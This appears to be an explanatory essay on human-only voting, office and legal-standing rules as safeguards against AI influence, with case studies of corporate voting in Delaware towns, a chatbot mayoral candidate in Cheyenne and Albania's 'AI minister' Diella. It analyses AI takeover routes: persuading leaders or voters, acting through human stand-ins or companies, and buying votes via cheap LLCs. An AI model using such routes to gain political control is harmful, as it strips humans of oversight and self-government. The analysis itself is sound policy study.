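# Human-only rules for voting, public office, company boards and legal standing as a protection against AI influence

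## Votes and offices as influence that money cannot buy directly

Human-only rules are laws that allow only humans to vote, hold certain offices or bring certain kinds of claims in court. Most legal systems have many such rules, though their drafters seldom had machines in mind. Election laws give the vote to adult citizens, constitutions set age limits for members of parliament, and company statutes in many countries require directors to be individuals. These rules have drawn attention lately because AI systems may come to earn or control a large part of the world's wealth. A rich actor can buy land, factories, computing power and labour, but it cannot lawfully buy a vote in a general election or a seat on a court. Human-only rules might therefore let humans keep making formal decisions even after losing most of their economic power.

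Existing cases can partly show how well human-only rules would hold. Companies already vote in some town elections, people have put AI systems forward for public office and company boards, lawyers have sued on behalf of animals, and some states have run for decades with electorates that excluded most of their workers.

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A legal person is anything that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and the usual non-human example is a company. Salib and Goldstein (2026), who propose giving AI systems rights of this kind, describe companies as non-human agents that already have basic private-law rights. Private-law rights do not include political rights, which are the rights to vote, stand for election and hold public office. In most places, a company can own a newspaper, hire lobbyists and sue the city, but it cannot vote for the city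 council. Getting rich takes only private-law rights, so an AI system could in principle become very rich, in its own name or through a company, without having any political rights.

### Why influence usually follows resources

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a precise form to the idea that wealth turns into control. Christiano considers a world in which humans control 99% of resources, helped by aligned AI, which pursues what people intend. An unaligned AI, whose aims conflict with theirs, controls the other 1%. If the human side is divided into 99 equally rich groups, each has as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can also gain influence as well as that AI can, each should end up with as much influence as it does, and humans together should expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future.

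The conclusion depends on that "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win the group a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from a proof in game theory in which the first player borrows whatever winning strategy the second might have. Flexible influence serves many different goals, and it comes from flexible resources, which are money, computing power and other assets that an owner can use for almost any purpose.

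*Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* gives the mathematics behind the example. In a unit-sum game, n players divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. In a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, can hold its opponents to an expected share of at most 1/k if it knows their policy. It divides itself into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and every team draws its actions at random from the opponents' policy. By symmetry, each team then expects the same share as the opponents. The 99% example is the case k = 100.

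The guarantee weakens as the majority shrinks. A coalition of exactly two thirds can secure two thirds, but a reader commenting on the post reports games in which a coalition just short of that size cannot get more than half. A minority has no useful guarantee. The proof uses a game in which each player picks one of k options and the total is split equally among everyone who picked the most popular one. A coalition with more than half the players can choose an option at random and have all its members pick it. Outsiders guess that option one time in k, so with a thousand options they expect at most a thousandth of the total between them. In a plain auction, by contrast, a tenth of the money still buys about a tenth of the goods. But humans who held only 10% of resources could no longer rely on the argument that applied when they held 99%.

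Christiano offers the assumption as a premise, and it has critics. Wei Dai, replying to the post, argued that an unaligned AI might use strategies too complex for humans to understand and copy, and that an AI that defers to its users will inherit their mistakes. Christiano shared part of the worry, writing that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", a concern that applies equally to votes.

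Humans might grow richer and still lose influence over the future. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* says that humans care about their share of that influence as well as their absolute wealth. It compares this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

### Why a vote per head is different

Giving each person one vote, and AI systems none, breaks the symmetry that the strategy-stealing theorem depends on. In a symmetric game, two players who act the same way get the same result, whoever they are. Under a human-only franchise, a person with no savings has a vote and an AI system with a billion dollars does not. People usually worry that an unaligned AI will have a strategy that humans cannot copy. Human-only voting instead gives humans a strategy that the AI cannot copy, because it cannot lawfully exchange computing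 power for a ballot.

One vote per person would not be enough protection without the restriction to humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that copying software takes only hardware, and that people can build hardware quickly for as long as its output pays for it. Digital minds could therefore outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If each of them had a vote, people with money could buy votes by buying hardware to run more voters. In a town with 10,000 human voters, an owner who registered 10,001 loyal copies would have a majority. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds.

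Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) observe in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" presupposes separate persons whom officials can count. It is not obvious how many persons to count when an AI system can split into identical copies, merge them and restore an earlier version of itself. A human-only rule avoids this problem by excluding such systems from the count, which is a practical advantage even for someone who thinks the systems deserve some other kind of political voice.

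### Formal and effective influence

Human-only rules protect formal influence, which is the legal power to make or block a decision. They don't guarantee effective influence, which is how far an actor's wishes change the decision. A minister who signs whatever her adviser drafts has all the formal influence but very little effective influence. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, draw much the same distinction within organisations, between formal authority, "the right to decide", and real authority, "the effective control over decisions".

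An AI system could be that adviser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that in a government or company with a strict chain of command, an AI need only influence the leaders, because they direct everyone else. One of its examples is a dictator who furthers an AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. A mass electorate should be harder to influence, since a persuader has to reach far more people, but how much harder is unclear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which suggests that lack of skill will not be the obstacle, and software can hold many conversations at once. However, winning a written exchange falls short of changing how a person votes.

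Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme AI persuasion, for example with "guardian" AIs that stand between people and the persuading system. They also compare restrictions on the speech of very capable AI systems to campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires and corporations may use their money. Both measures would have to be added to a human-only rule, because AI systems could still shape voters' opinions even if only humans could vote.

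### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that in a hypothetical economy humans hold 10% of all wealth and AI systems hold the other 90%. Humans would then have about 10% of the say over where goods go in an auction. They would also have 10% of the say if votes were allocated by shares, as they are among company shareholders. Under a human-only rule with one vote per person, they would have 100%.

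Their overall formal share depends on how many important decisions go each way. If half go by heads and half by wealth, it is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%.

If only a tenth go by heads, it is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%.

If a fraction h of decisions is made by one vote per person and the rest by wealth, humans' share of the formal say is h + (1 − h)w, where w is their share of wealth. When humans hold 10% of wealth, they keep more than half of the formal say only if h is above four ninths, or about 44%.

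| Human share of wealth | Half of decisions by heads | A tenth of decisions by heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 19% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 10.9% |

In the table, humans who lose nine tenths of their remaining wealth lose 4.5 points of formal say when half of all decisions are made by one vote per person. Across the first row, they lose 36 points as voters decide fewer questions. Once humans hold only a small share of wealth, how many questions voters decide matters far more than how much wealth humans have left.

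The calculation treats all important decisions as equally important. It also averages voting weights, which don't measure how often a voter wins. A shareholder with 10% of the votes loses every simple-majority vote in which the other 90% act together. Finally, it separates decisions made by human votes from those made by money, though in practice each influences the other. A parliament elected by humans can tax wealth and rewrite company law, which gives human voters influence over matters that money would otherwise settle, while wealthy actors can influence the parliament by paying for lobbying and advertising.

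### How a human-only rule can fail

A human-only rule has some protection against its own repeal. Anyone who wants to repeal it by ordinary means must win over the voters or their elected officials, all of whom are human under the rule. An AI system with 90% of the wealth still could not vote to repeal it. Voting by shares lacks this safeguard, because whoever holds 90% of the shares can usually change the voting rules.

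The same mechanism would protect a wider franchise. If humans gave AIs the vote and AI voters came to outnumber human voters, humans could not restore the human-only rule without AI voters' consent. A single repeal might therefore be permanent, and if AIs were copied as quickly as Shulman and Bostrom describe, humans could have little time to reverse it before they were outnumbered.

Humans might still choose to repeal the human-only rule, for reasons that many of them would respect. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a cognitive makeup like that of an ordinary adult. She has no say over the laws and economic arrangements she lives under, though she appears to have much the same interest in taking part in politics as anyone else. The paper calls this problem "wrongful disenfranchisement". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on the political philosophy of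 John Rawls to argue that an AI with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good would count as a person even if it felt nothing. They do not think that any current system qualifies, and they reject simply extending human rights to such persons, partly because of the problem of counting votes. Bostrom and Shulman leave more room for restriction. They argue that even if two minds have equal moral status, there may be overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of one that came from illegal mass copying. The human-only rule is unjust if the moral case for AI voters is sound, and even an unsound case endangers the rule if it is persuasive.

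Repeal is the most open of five ways in which a human-only rule can fail.

1. Voters or legislators repeal the rule, whether from conviction, from self-interest or because someone has persuaded them to.
2. A court reinterprets it. Many statutes speak of a "person" without saying which kind, and judges who read the word to include companies or AI systems can open an office or a right to them without any vote.
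3. An AI system, or its owner, avoids the rule through a company or a human stand-in. The company uses rights that the law gives to companies, or the human holds the office and follows the machine's instructions.
4. Decisions move to bodies that the rule does not cover, such as a company board, a private arbitrator or a software platform. No one need intend this. It can be part of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence by small steps as institutions come to need human work, taxes and consent less.
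5. Someone overrides it by force. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to supervise autonomous security and military forces jointly, so that nobody can use them for a coup. They add that a society which has grown to overwhelming military dominance may find coercion cheap.

In the illustration, repeal and reinterpretation reduce the 100% share that humans have in a vote by heads. Moving decisions to other bodies reduces h instead. A stand-in changes neither number, so the formal share stays at 55% while the effective share falls. Force makes the whole calculation irrelevant. A rule that only humans may vote still holds when they vote as a machine advised them, though it does not protect their judgement, so persuading voters is not a sixth way for the rule to fail.

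## Elections in which companies may vote: Delaware towns and other local polls

Companies can already vote in a few small towns in Delaware. The best documented is Fenwick Island, a resort town with just under 400 residents. In 2008 the state legislature amended the town's charter so that companies and trusts owning property there could vote for the town council. *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes one of these voters, a 65-room hotel.

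Karsnitz (2026), the state judge who heard a challenge to the arrangement in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, quotes the charter's conditions. The company or trust, which the charter calls an "artificial entity", must be a Delaware entity and own property in the town on 1 March before the election. It gets one vote however many properties it owns. A human who is a US citizen and at least 18 must cast that vote under a notarised power of attorney, a document that authorises one party to act for another. This requirement contradicts the statement in WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* that human beings did not cast these ballots.

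*Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026), filed by the ACLU of Delaware, which brought the challenge, reports that 214 entities were on the town's roll in October 2025, about 12% of its voters. In the 2024 election, entities cast 109 votes, about 23% of the ballots. These figures imply a roll of nearly 1,800 voters and a turnout of about 474. Most people on the roll must therefore be human owners who live elsewhere, whom Fenwick has allowed to vote since 1953. If the roll was much the same in 2024, about half of the entities voted, compared with fewer than a quarter of the humans.

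Most of the entities are trusts, so the figures may be less alarming than they sound. Families often put a house into a trust to simplify inheritance. The Town of Fenwick Island's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) argues that non-residents vote because they own property, whatever legal form the owner takes. If trusts could not vote, a couple who could vote as owners would lose that vote by moving their beach house into a trust.

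Still, none of the quoted conditions concerns who runs the entity. A company whose decisions were all made by an AI system could register if it met the conditions and found a human citizen to cast its ballot. That person might have to vote as the company instructed. Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group supporting the challenge, cites a Delaware ruling that an agent's duty of loyalty can include obeying decisions the agent disagrees with. It is unclear whether that duty extends to a secret ballot, and a company would struggle to check how the person voted. But requiring a human to cast the ballot does not ensure that a human decides how the company votes.

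Spotlight Delaware (2026) lists Henlopen Acres, Dagsboro, Bethel and Dewey Beach as other towns that let entities vote for mayors or councils. The Henlopen Acres charter covers every non-resident owner, "whether a person, or artificial entity". The Dewey Beach clause that Karsnitz quotes is much narrower. It covers a person who both created and manages a trust that owns property, so it would not help an AI-run company. Some charters let companies vote only in referendums, and the League of Women Voters of Delaware (2019) found several too vague to interpret after a member read every charter in the state. Delaware leaves voter eligibility in nearly all its municipalities to these charters. The legislature must approve charter changes, but it often does so with little debate, according to Spotlight Delaware.

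### How many votes money could add

In Fenwick's 2024 election, four candidates competed for three seats, and the third-placed candidate beat the fourth by 55 votes. The year before, the lowest-placed winner's margin was 42 votes. The ACLU points out that entities cast more votes than the margin in either year. This shows only that they could have decided the 2024 result. If each of the 109 entities voted for exactly one of the third- and fourth-placed candidates, at least 83 would have had to back the third-placed candidate to change the outcome. Karsnitz called the claim speculative.

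Someone trying to overturn a margin of 55 would need 56 new votes. Delaware's standard charges for a limited liability company (LLC) have been $110 to form one and $300 a year in tax. Fifty-six companies would therefore cost

56 × ($110 + $300) = $22,960.

The town has only about 800 properties, which should make owning property the harder condition to meet, but the charter sets no minimum ownership share and no limit on how many entities can register through the same property. On the ACLU's reading, 56 companies could each own a small part of one house and each have a vote.

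The ACLU contrasts this with Mountain Village, Colorado, which excluded artificial entities and required non-resident voters to own at least half of a property. A federal appeals court upheld those rules, partly because owners could not gain votes by repeatedly dividing a property. A federal court in Tennessee rejected Chattanooga's rule, which let non-residents vote if they owned a trivial amount of property. The table compares the cost of 56 votes under three ownership rules, assuming that a house costs $1 million and that companies may vote under each rule.

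| Ownership rule | Houses needed | Price of the houses |
|---|---|---|
| Any share of a house, as in Fenwick Island | 1 | $1 million |
| At least half a house per voter | 28 | $28 million |
| One vote per house | 56 | $56 million |

The buyer could sell the houses afterwards, so the votes would cost less than these prices. Under Fenwick's rule, once a buyer has one house, each further vote costs about $410 and requires a small change to the deed. Outvoting the entire 2024 turnout would take about 475 companies and $195,000 in fees. Companies thus raise the same difficulty as digital minds that their owners can copy.

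The buyer is still limited by the number of people available to cast the ballots. Spotlight Delaware reports that a person may vote only once in Fenwick, whether as a resident or for an entity. If so, the buyer needs 56 cooperative citizens who are not already voting there. The charter is less explicit, because it gives only one vote to a voter who is both a resident and an owner, or who owns several parcels, but counts each company as a separate voter. If one person may act for several companies, the buyer could need only one helper.

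### Newark's 31 votes and Seaford's failed plan

One person reportedly did cast that many ballots in Newark, a larger Delaware city whose charter let companies that owned property vote in referendums on borrowing. On 19 June 2018 the city asked voters to approve $27.6 million for a stormwater pond and other projects. Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections* reports that the agent of 31 LLCs, which owned 31 parcels of land, voted 31 times. With one parcel for every vote, the case was closer to the expensive last row of the table.

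The extra votes did not change any of the results. The closest of the four questions passed by 1,471 votes to 702, according to the official results (City of Newark, 2018). Residents still objected, and *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (Shannon, 2019) reports that the city council voted unanimously in March 2019 to request the change. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019), signed that July, barred artificial entities from voting in borrowing referendums and limited anyone who qualified both as an ordinary voter and as a property owner to one vote.

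Newark fixed the problem in 13 months. Companies had never voted for the state legislature, so the lawmakers who changed the charter answered only to human voters. A town council dominated by companies might not have asked for the change, but the legislature could still have imposed it.

The legislature came close to allowing more company voting in 2023. Seaford, a city of about 8,000 people, wanted to give votes to companies that owned property there. Its plan was stricter than Fenwick's. Delaware Public Media (2023) reports that an entity would have had to appoint someone to vote for it in person at city hall, and that a resident who owned an LLC would not have received a second vote. An AI-run company could still have qualified by sending a human. According to Bloomberg Law's *Businesses to Become Voters in Delaware Town's Economic Proposal*, about 230 entities would have become eligible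 in a city where only 340 people had voted that April. If all of them had voted alongside the same 340 people, they would have cast about 40% of the ballots.

The state House approved Seaford's plan by 35 votes to 6, AP reported, but the Senate declined to take it up and the bill expired. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 189* (2023), a competing bill to ban entity voting statewide, got out of committee but went no further.

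### The Fenwick lawsuit and the proposed amendment

The ACLU sued Fenwick in December 2025 under the Delaware constitution's requirement that all elections "shall be free and equal." It argued that votes cast on behalf of entities dilute the votes of natural persons. Judge Karsnitz dismissed the case on 26 May 2026. He read "equal" to mean that every ballot counts the same, and Fenwick gives a human voter and a company one vote each. He also found that the ACLU had not overcome the presumption that state laws are constitutional. He did not decide whether the constitution would ever require or forbid company voting.

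Karsnitz's opinion mentions machines, though no AI system was involved in the case. It opens with a philosopher's essay on personhood that refers to Saudi Arabia granting citizenship to a robot. Near the end, he writes that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town is a frightening idea but "the stuff of science fiction". He then leaves the policy to legislators. If a town had sold control of its council to a machine-run company, the reasoning about equal ballots would apply equally, because it concerns how much each ballot counts and takes the list of eligible voters as given.

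House Bill 430 would amend the state constitution so that only humans can vote in any Delaware election. The House passed it by 28 votes to 12 in June, exactly the two-thirds it needed, and the Senate passed it by 15 to 6, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* (2026). Fenwick's mayor objected that the state should not override a town's charter, according to Bellinger's *Delaware House Bill 430 could ban corporations from voting in municipal elections*.

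A constitutional amendment in Delaware must pass in two consecutive legislatures, and the second vote on this one can take place from January 2027. Delaware Public Media expects it to pass easily. Fenwick cancelled its August 2026 election because too few candidates stood. The state Supreme Court heard the ACLU's appeal in September, then paused the case on 13 November until 30 June 2027 to let the legislature decide. As of November 2026, entities can still vote in Fenwick, where the next election is due in August 2027.

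The amendment would be much harder to reverse than Newark's charter change. Any later attempt to let companies vote would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers twice, with an election in between, though not a referendum. Mike Brickner, who directs the ACLU of Delaware, cited proposals for AI-run companies as one reason to want an explicit ban even if his group might win in court. He noted that a ruling could be overturned. The amendment would bar companies from voting regardless of who owned or managed them, so it would also cover companies without human members.

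### London, Hong Kong and Sydney

The City of London, the capital's historic financial district, lets businesses appoint voters for its local council according to how many people work for them there. A firm with fewer than ten workers may appoint one. The number then rises by one for every five workers up to fifty, and by one for every fifty after that, so a firm with 3,500 workers may appoint 79. The appointees are humans who generally must have worked in the City or served on the firm's board. Each casts a secret ballot and may ignore the employer's wishes. This makes the London rule much safer than Fenwick's against an AI-run company. A company with many servers and no employees would have at most one appointee, and might have none if no human qualified. However much money it had, it could add voters only by employing more people.

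In Hong Kong, some companies can vote for members of the legislature, which governs more than seven million people. Functional constituencies, which represent industries and professions, fill 30 of the Legislative Council's 90 seats, and in some of them the electors are companies or associations. Each elector chooses an authorised representative to cast its ballot, who must be a registered human voter with a substantial connection to it. An AI-run company could vote only if it belonged to a category of bodies that the law recognises for its industry. This requirement would stop someone from gaining votes by registering hundreds of new companies just before an election, but it also lets the government decide which interests are represented.

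In Sydney, a 2014 state law gave two votes to each eligible business that owned or occupied property in the central council area, while a resident had one. Enrolment was compulsory for these businesses, and each nominated two humans to cast its votes. In 2023 the state parliament removed the double vote and the compulsion, but a business can still choose to nominate one voter, as in other councils in New South Wales. An AI-run company that owned or rented premises could presumably nominate a voter too.

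### The law behind human elections in the United States

The US Constitution implies that voters are human but does not expressly require it. "The People of the several States" choose the House of Representatives, and several amendments bar states from denying citizens the vote because of race or sex, or because of age once they are 18. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born or naturalised in the country, and a company can be neither. But the voting amendments do not forbid states from adding other voters, and companies are excluded mostly by state constitutions and election laws.

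Even limiting the vote to "citizens" might not exclude companies. The ACLU also relied on a provision of Delaware's constitution that gives citizens the vote in statewide general elections. Karsnitz replied that it did not cover town elections, and added that "citizen" would not necessarily exclude the entities voting in Fenwick. He did not base his decision on that remark, and the ACLU had not argued the point, but the remark shows how a judge could interpret a human-only rule to include companies.

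The best-known judicial statement on the other side comes from *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964). Alabama had drawn legislative districts with very unequal populations, which gave some people's votes far more weight than others'. The US Supreme Court required roughly equal populations and wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres". Free Speech For People read the case as reserving the vote for natural persons, which goes further than the decision, since no company in the case was seeking to vote. The Court's reasoning would still make it very hard for a state to defend letting companies vote for its legislature. For now, an AI-run company cannot vote in any state or federal election, however much property it owns.

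The Supreme Court has made an exception for some special districts, public bodies with a narrow task such as supplying water. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), it upheld a Californian system that gave landowners votes in proportion to the value of their land and gave other residents no vote. The district had 77 residents, and four companies farmed 85% of its land. One of them, J.G. Boswell Company, had enough votes to choose most of the board. The majority accepted this because the district existed mainly to store and distribute water for farming, and landowners paid nearly all its costs. Nobody in the case challenged the companies' right to vote, but the Court noted that landowners could vote whether or not they were natural persons.

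*Ball v. James* (1981) extended the exception to a much larger body, the Salt River district in Arizona, which allocated votes by acreage but also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in the Phoenix area. The Court decided, five to four, that these sales did not make the district an ordinary government that had to give each resident an equal vote. Lower courts have limited the exception. A federal appeals court refused to apply it to the Kansas State Board of Agriculture, where private associations chose the members, because the board's powers affected every resident's daily life. Fenwick Island would fail the same test, since it runs a police force, levies taxes and controls building.

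In a district like the one in *Salyer*, an AI-run company could vote wherever state law lets companies do so, and it would gain votes with every piece of land it bought, because the Californian system counts wealth directly. Fenwick gives such a company only one vote, so its owner would have to create another company to get a second. A state could keep every ordinary election human-only and still give non-human owners control over water or power by moving those decisions to a special district.

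## Public office: a chatbot candidate in Cheyenne and an AI minister in Albania

Even if only humans can vote, they could still choose a machine to govern them unless a separate rule bars machines from office. In 2024 a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, faced such a rule when he tried to enter a chatbot in the mayoral election. A year later Albania's prime minister presented a chatbot as a member of his cabinet, and the dispute over its status went to the country's Constitutional Court.

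### VIC and AI Steve

Victor Miller built the chatbot, called VIC, on OpenAI's ChatGPT. He wanted it to stand for mayor and promised to carry out its decisions if it won. Wyoming lets only a "qualified elector" stand for such an office, meaning a US citizen who is at least 18, lives in the state and is entitled to vote there. The Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, told the city clerk that VIC was ineligible because a qualified elector had to be a real person. Gray could only advise, because local clerks decide who goes on the ballot in a city election. They accepted Miller, a qualified elector, as a candidate under his own name.

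Miller received 327 of about 11,500 votes, just under 3%, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Kayser-Bril rejects Miller's claim to have been the first person to put AI directly on a ballot, because Miller himself was the candidate.

Wyoming's rule held, partly because it was easy to apply. A clerk can check a candidate's age, address and registration before printing the ballot, and nobody has to sue. But no election law stops a human office-holder from following an AI system's advice on everything, so VIC would in effect have made the decisions if Miller had won and kept his promise. Miller would also have depended on OpenAI, the chatbot's supplier. OpenAI acted against VIC during the campaign because its policies forbade political campaigning with its models, and it could presumably have acted against a sitting mayor's chatbot too.

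In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that discussed policy with voters, and received 179 votes. British law allows candidates to use a name they are commonly known by, so "AI" could appear on the ballot in Brighton, unlike in Cheyenne. The candidate was still Endacott, who would have taken the seat and cast the votes in Parliament if he had won.

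Kayser-Bril describes several earlier attempts, none of which put a machine in office. In 2017 Evgeny Rodionov, a Russian YouTuber, started a petition to get Alisa, the technology company Yandex's virtual assistant, onto the presidential ballot, but he seems never to have submitted the candidacy. In 2023 Romania's prime minister introduced Ion, a program meant to summarise what citizens wanted, as an "AI councilor". Ion was only supposed to advise, so it didn't have to be elected or eligible for office. The prime minister's live conversation with it later appeared to have been staged, and its website had stopped responding by early 2025. The Albanian government claimed a higher rank for its chatbot.

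### The decrees on Diella

The Albanian government developed Diella with Microsoft and launched it in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama, whose Socialist Party had won that year's election, presented Diella as a minister. He promised that public tenders, in which firms bid for state contracts, would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

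The presidential decrees made Rama responsible for Diella but did not appoint it as a minister. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed decree 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister. Under Article 2, he shall "also exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella, according to the translation in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Decree 333, signed three days later, appointed 16 ministers and repeated Rama's responsibility for Diella in his entry.

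The English versions differ over what Rama was supposed to establish. The term is "virtual Ministry" in the Albanian Government's English cabinet list, but Albanian reports of the decrees use "virtual minister". A minister is the person in charge of a ministry, which is an institution with staff and a budget. The court later had to consider both possibilities.

When journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. His office said that Article 2 gave the prime minister a specific function, which the winning party had proposed, and that Rama met the constitutional requirements. The statement, reported in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, did not address Diella's qualifications.

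Diella could hardly have qualified as a minister. Under Article 103 of the constitution, a minister must be eligible for election to parliament, which is limited to citizens aged 18 or over. A minister may not hold another state post or help to run a profit-making company. New ministers also swear on their honour, with a hand on the constitution, to carry out their duties responsibly. DW reads Article 100, on how the Council of Ministers (the Albanian cabinet) takes decisions, as also limiting membership to natural persons, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The citizenship requirement is probably the stronger objection, because it does not depend on what counts as deliberation.

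The government nevertheless kept using the title. The Council of Ministers' website called Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, in a text reproduced by Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. When parliament met on 18 September, Rama showed a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, on the chamber's screens. The script included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition deputies banged on their tables and the session ended after 25 minutes, according to Fortune (2025). They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

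### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. They also argued that Diella lacked the qualities a minister must have and, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank. NOA reported in November 2025 that the full court would take the case.

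The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied.

Article 131 of the constitution allows Albania's Constitutional Court to review "normative acts", which are rules that apply to an open class of people or situations, such as a regulation on how ministries must run their tenders. The passages on Diella addressed only the newly appointed prime minister, so the court held that they were individual and outside this kind of review. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) also quotes a finding that the text was not enough legal basis on its own for new powers, duties or structures. That finding helped to defeat the deputies, but it also limits Rama, because he cannot cite the decrees as the source of a power that he or Diella did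 not already have.

The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. It accepted that the complaint about the president might be such a dispute, because the deputies said he had intruded on the powers of parliament, the prime minister and the Council of Ministers. Thirty-nine deputies had signed, more than the one fifth (28 of 140) needed to ask for the review of a general rule. To have standing in a dispute over powers, however, they had to identify a power that belonged directly to them as a group and that someone had infringed. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court found that they had not.

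This left nobody with both the right and the wish to sue. Parliament might have sued to defend its own powers, but the Socialists controlled it. The prime minister could have complained that the president had given him an unconstitutional duty, but his own party had proposed it. In Cheyenne, a clerk had to check the candidate's eligibility even if nobody complained, whereas Albania's rule on ministers could be enforced only if someone whom the court would hear brought a challenge.

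The remaining ground was the court's power to examine whether the holder of a constitutional office is eligible for it. The court found no such office-holder because the decrees, whatever their wording, did not appoint Diella to the Council of Ministers or any other constitutional body. The judgment describes the "virtual minister" as an AI program that is not "a real natural person with legal capacity" and cannot act independently. The court concluded that the rules on eligibility, incompatible posts and the verification of appointments do not apply to Diella because it has no rights of its own. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which quotes this passage, also reports that the court thought Diella was not a ministry because, unlike a ministry, it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

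One judge agreed with the result but argued, in a separate opinion summarised by Radio Nacional, that the case should have ended once the court found that the passages were not general rules. The deputies had made no formal request about disputed powers or eligibility, and a court may choose which law applies to a request but may not change the request itself. The judge also feared that the court's further findings could block later cases, because courts normally refuse to reopen a question they have already decided.

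### Whether calling a program a minister has legal effect

Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They argued that the court should have ruled on the substance, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They said that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised, and so was not only a political choice or a matter of image. They would have struck down the passages as unconstitutional.

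The majority and the dissenters agree that a program cannot be a minister, but they differ over whether the government had tried to make it one. The majority looked at the legal effects of the decrees and found no appointment, so there was nothing to annul. The dissenters considered the official use of the title itself a breach. Citizens use a minister's title to identify who is answerable for a decision, and they may be misled about that even if the title confers no power. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert whom DW interviewed, similarly said that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is inseparable from a physical person and that person's responsibilities.

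Normally, a court can remove a candidate who fails the eligibility conditions for public office. In the majority's view, those conditions don't apply to Diella because it is software. This is sensible, since a minimum age for office doesn't apply to a ministry's accounting software either. But it had the odd result that the deputies could not obtain a ruling that the government must stop calling its software a minister.

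A challenge might end differently if a future decree named Diella as the seventeenth minister, with a seat and a vote in the cabinet. The court could no longer say that nobody had made an appointment, and its power to examine eligibility exists for appointments to constitutional offices. Its description of Diella suggests that it would find the program ineligible. Giving the program legal personality might not change that, because the judgment refers to a natural person and the constitution limits the post to citizens. But the court has not decided such a case, and someone with standing would still have to bring it.

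News reports drew opposite conclusions from the outcome. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) said Diella's appointment and operation remained in force, whereas ATV stressed that the court had not confirmed the appointment as constitutional. ATV's reading is closer to the judgment, because although the passages in the decrees remain in force, the court found that they never appointed Diella to anything.

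### Limits on the use of AI in government

Although it could have stopped there, the court also explained how public bodies may use artificial intelligence, noting that it had never before taken a position on the subject. Public powers come from the constitution and the law, and belong to the bodies and officials to whom the law gives them. Using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" such a power. The official who holds it stays responsible for whatever he does through an AI system and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

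The judgment also requires a clear and foreseeable legal basis for using AI to exercise public power, especially where the results may affect citizens' rights. It requires institutions to provide human oversight, cybersecurity and data protection, and to guard against discrimination and algorithmic bias. They must also be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised its data.

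These statements offer more protection than the court's treatment of the title. If Diella issued an order awarding a contract and no competent official had adopted it, the order should have no legal authority. The government could not defend the order by saying that the machine had decided, or avoid liability by blaming the software. The statements would also apply to a system with no avatar or title, because they concern public powers in general. But the court did not need them to reject the request, so a later court might treat them as non-binding guidance.

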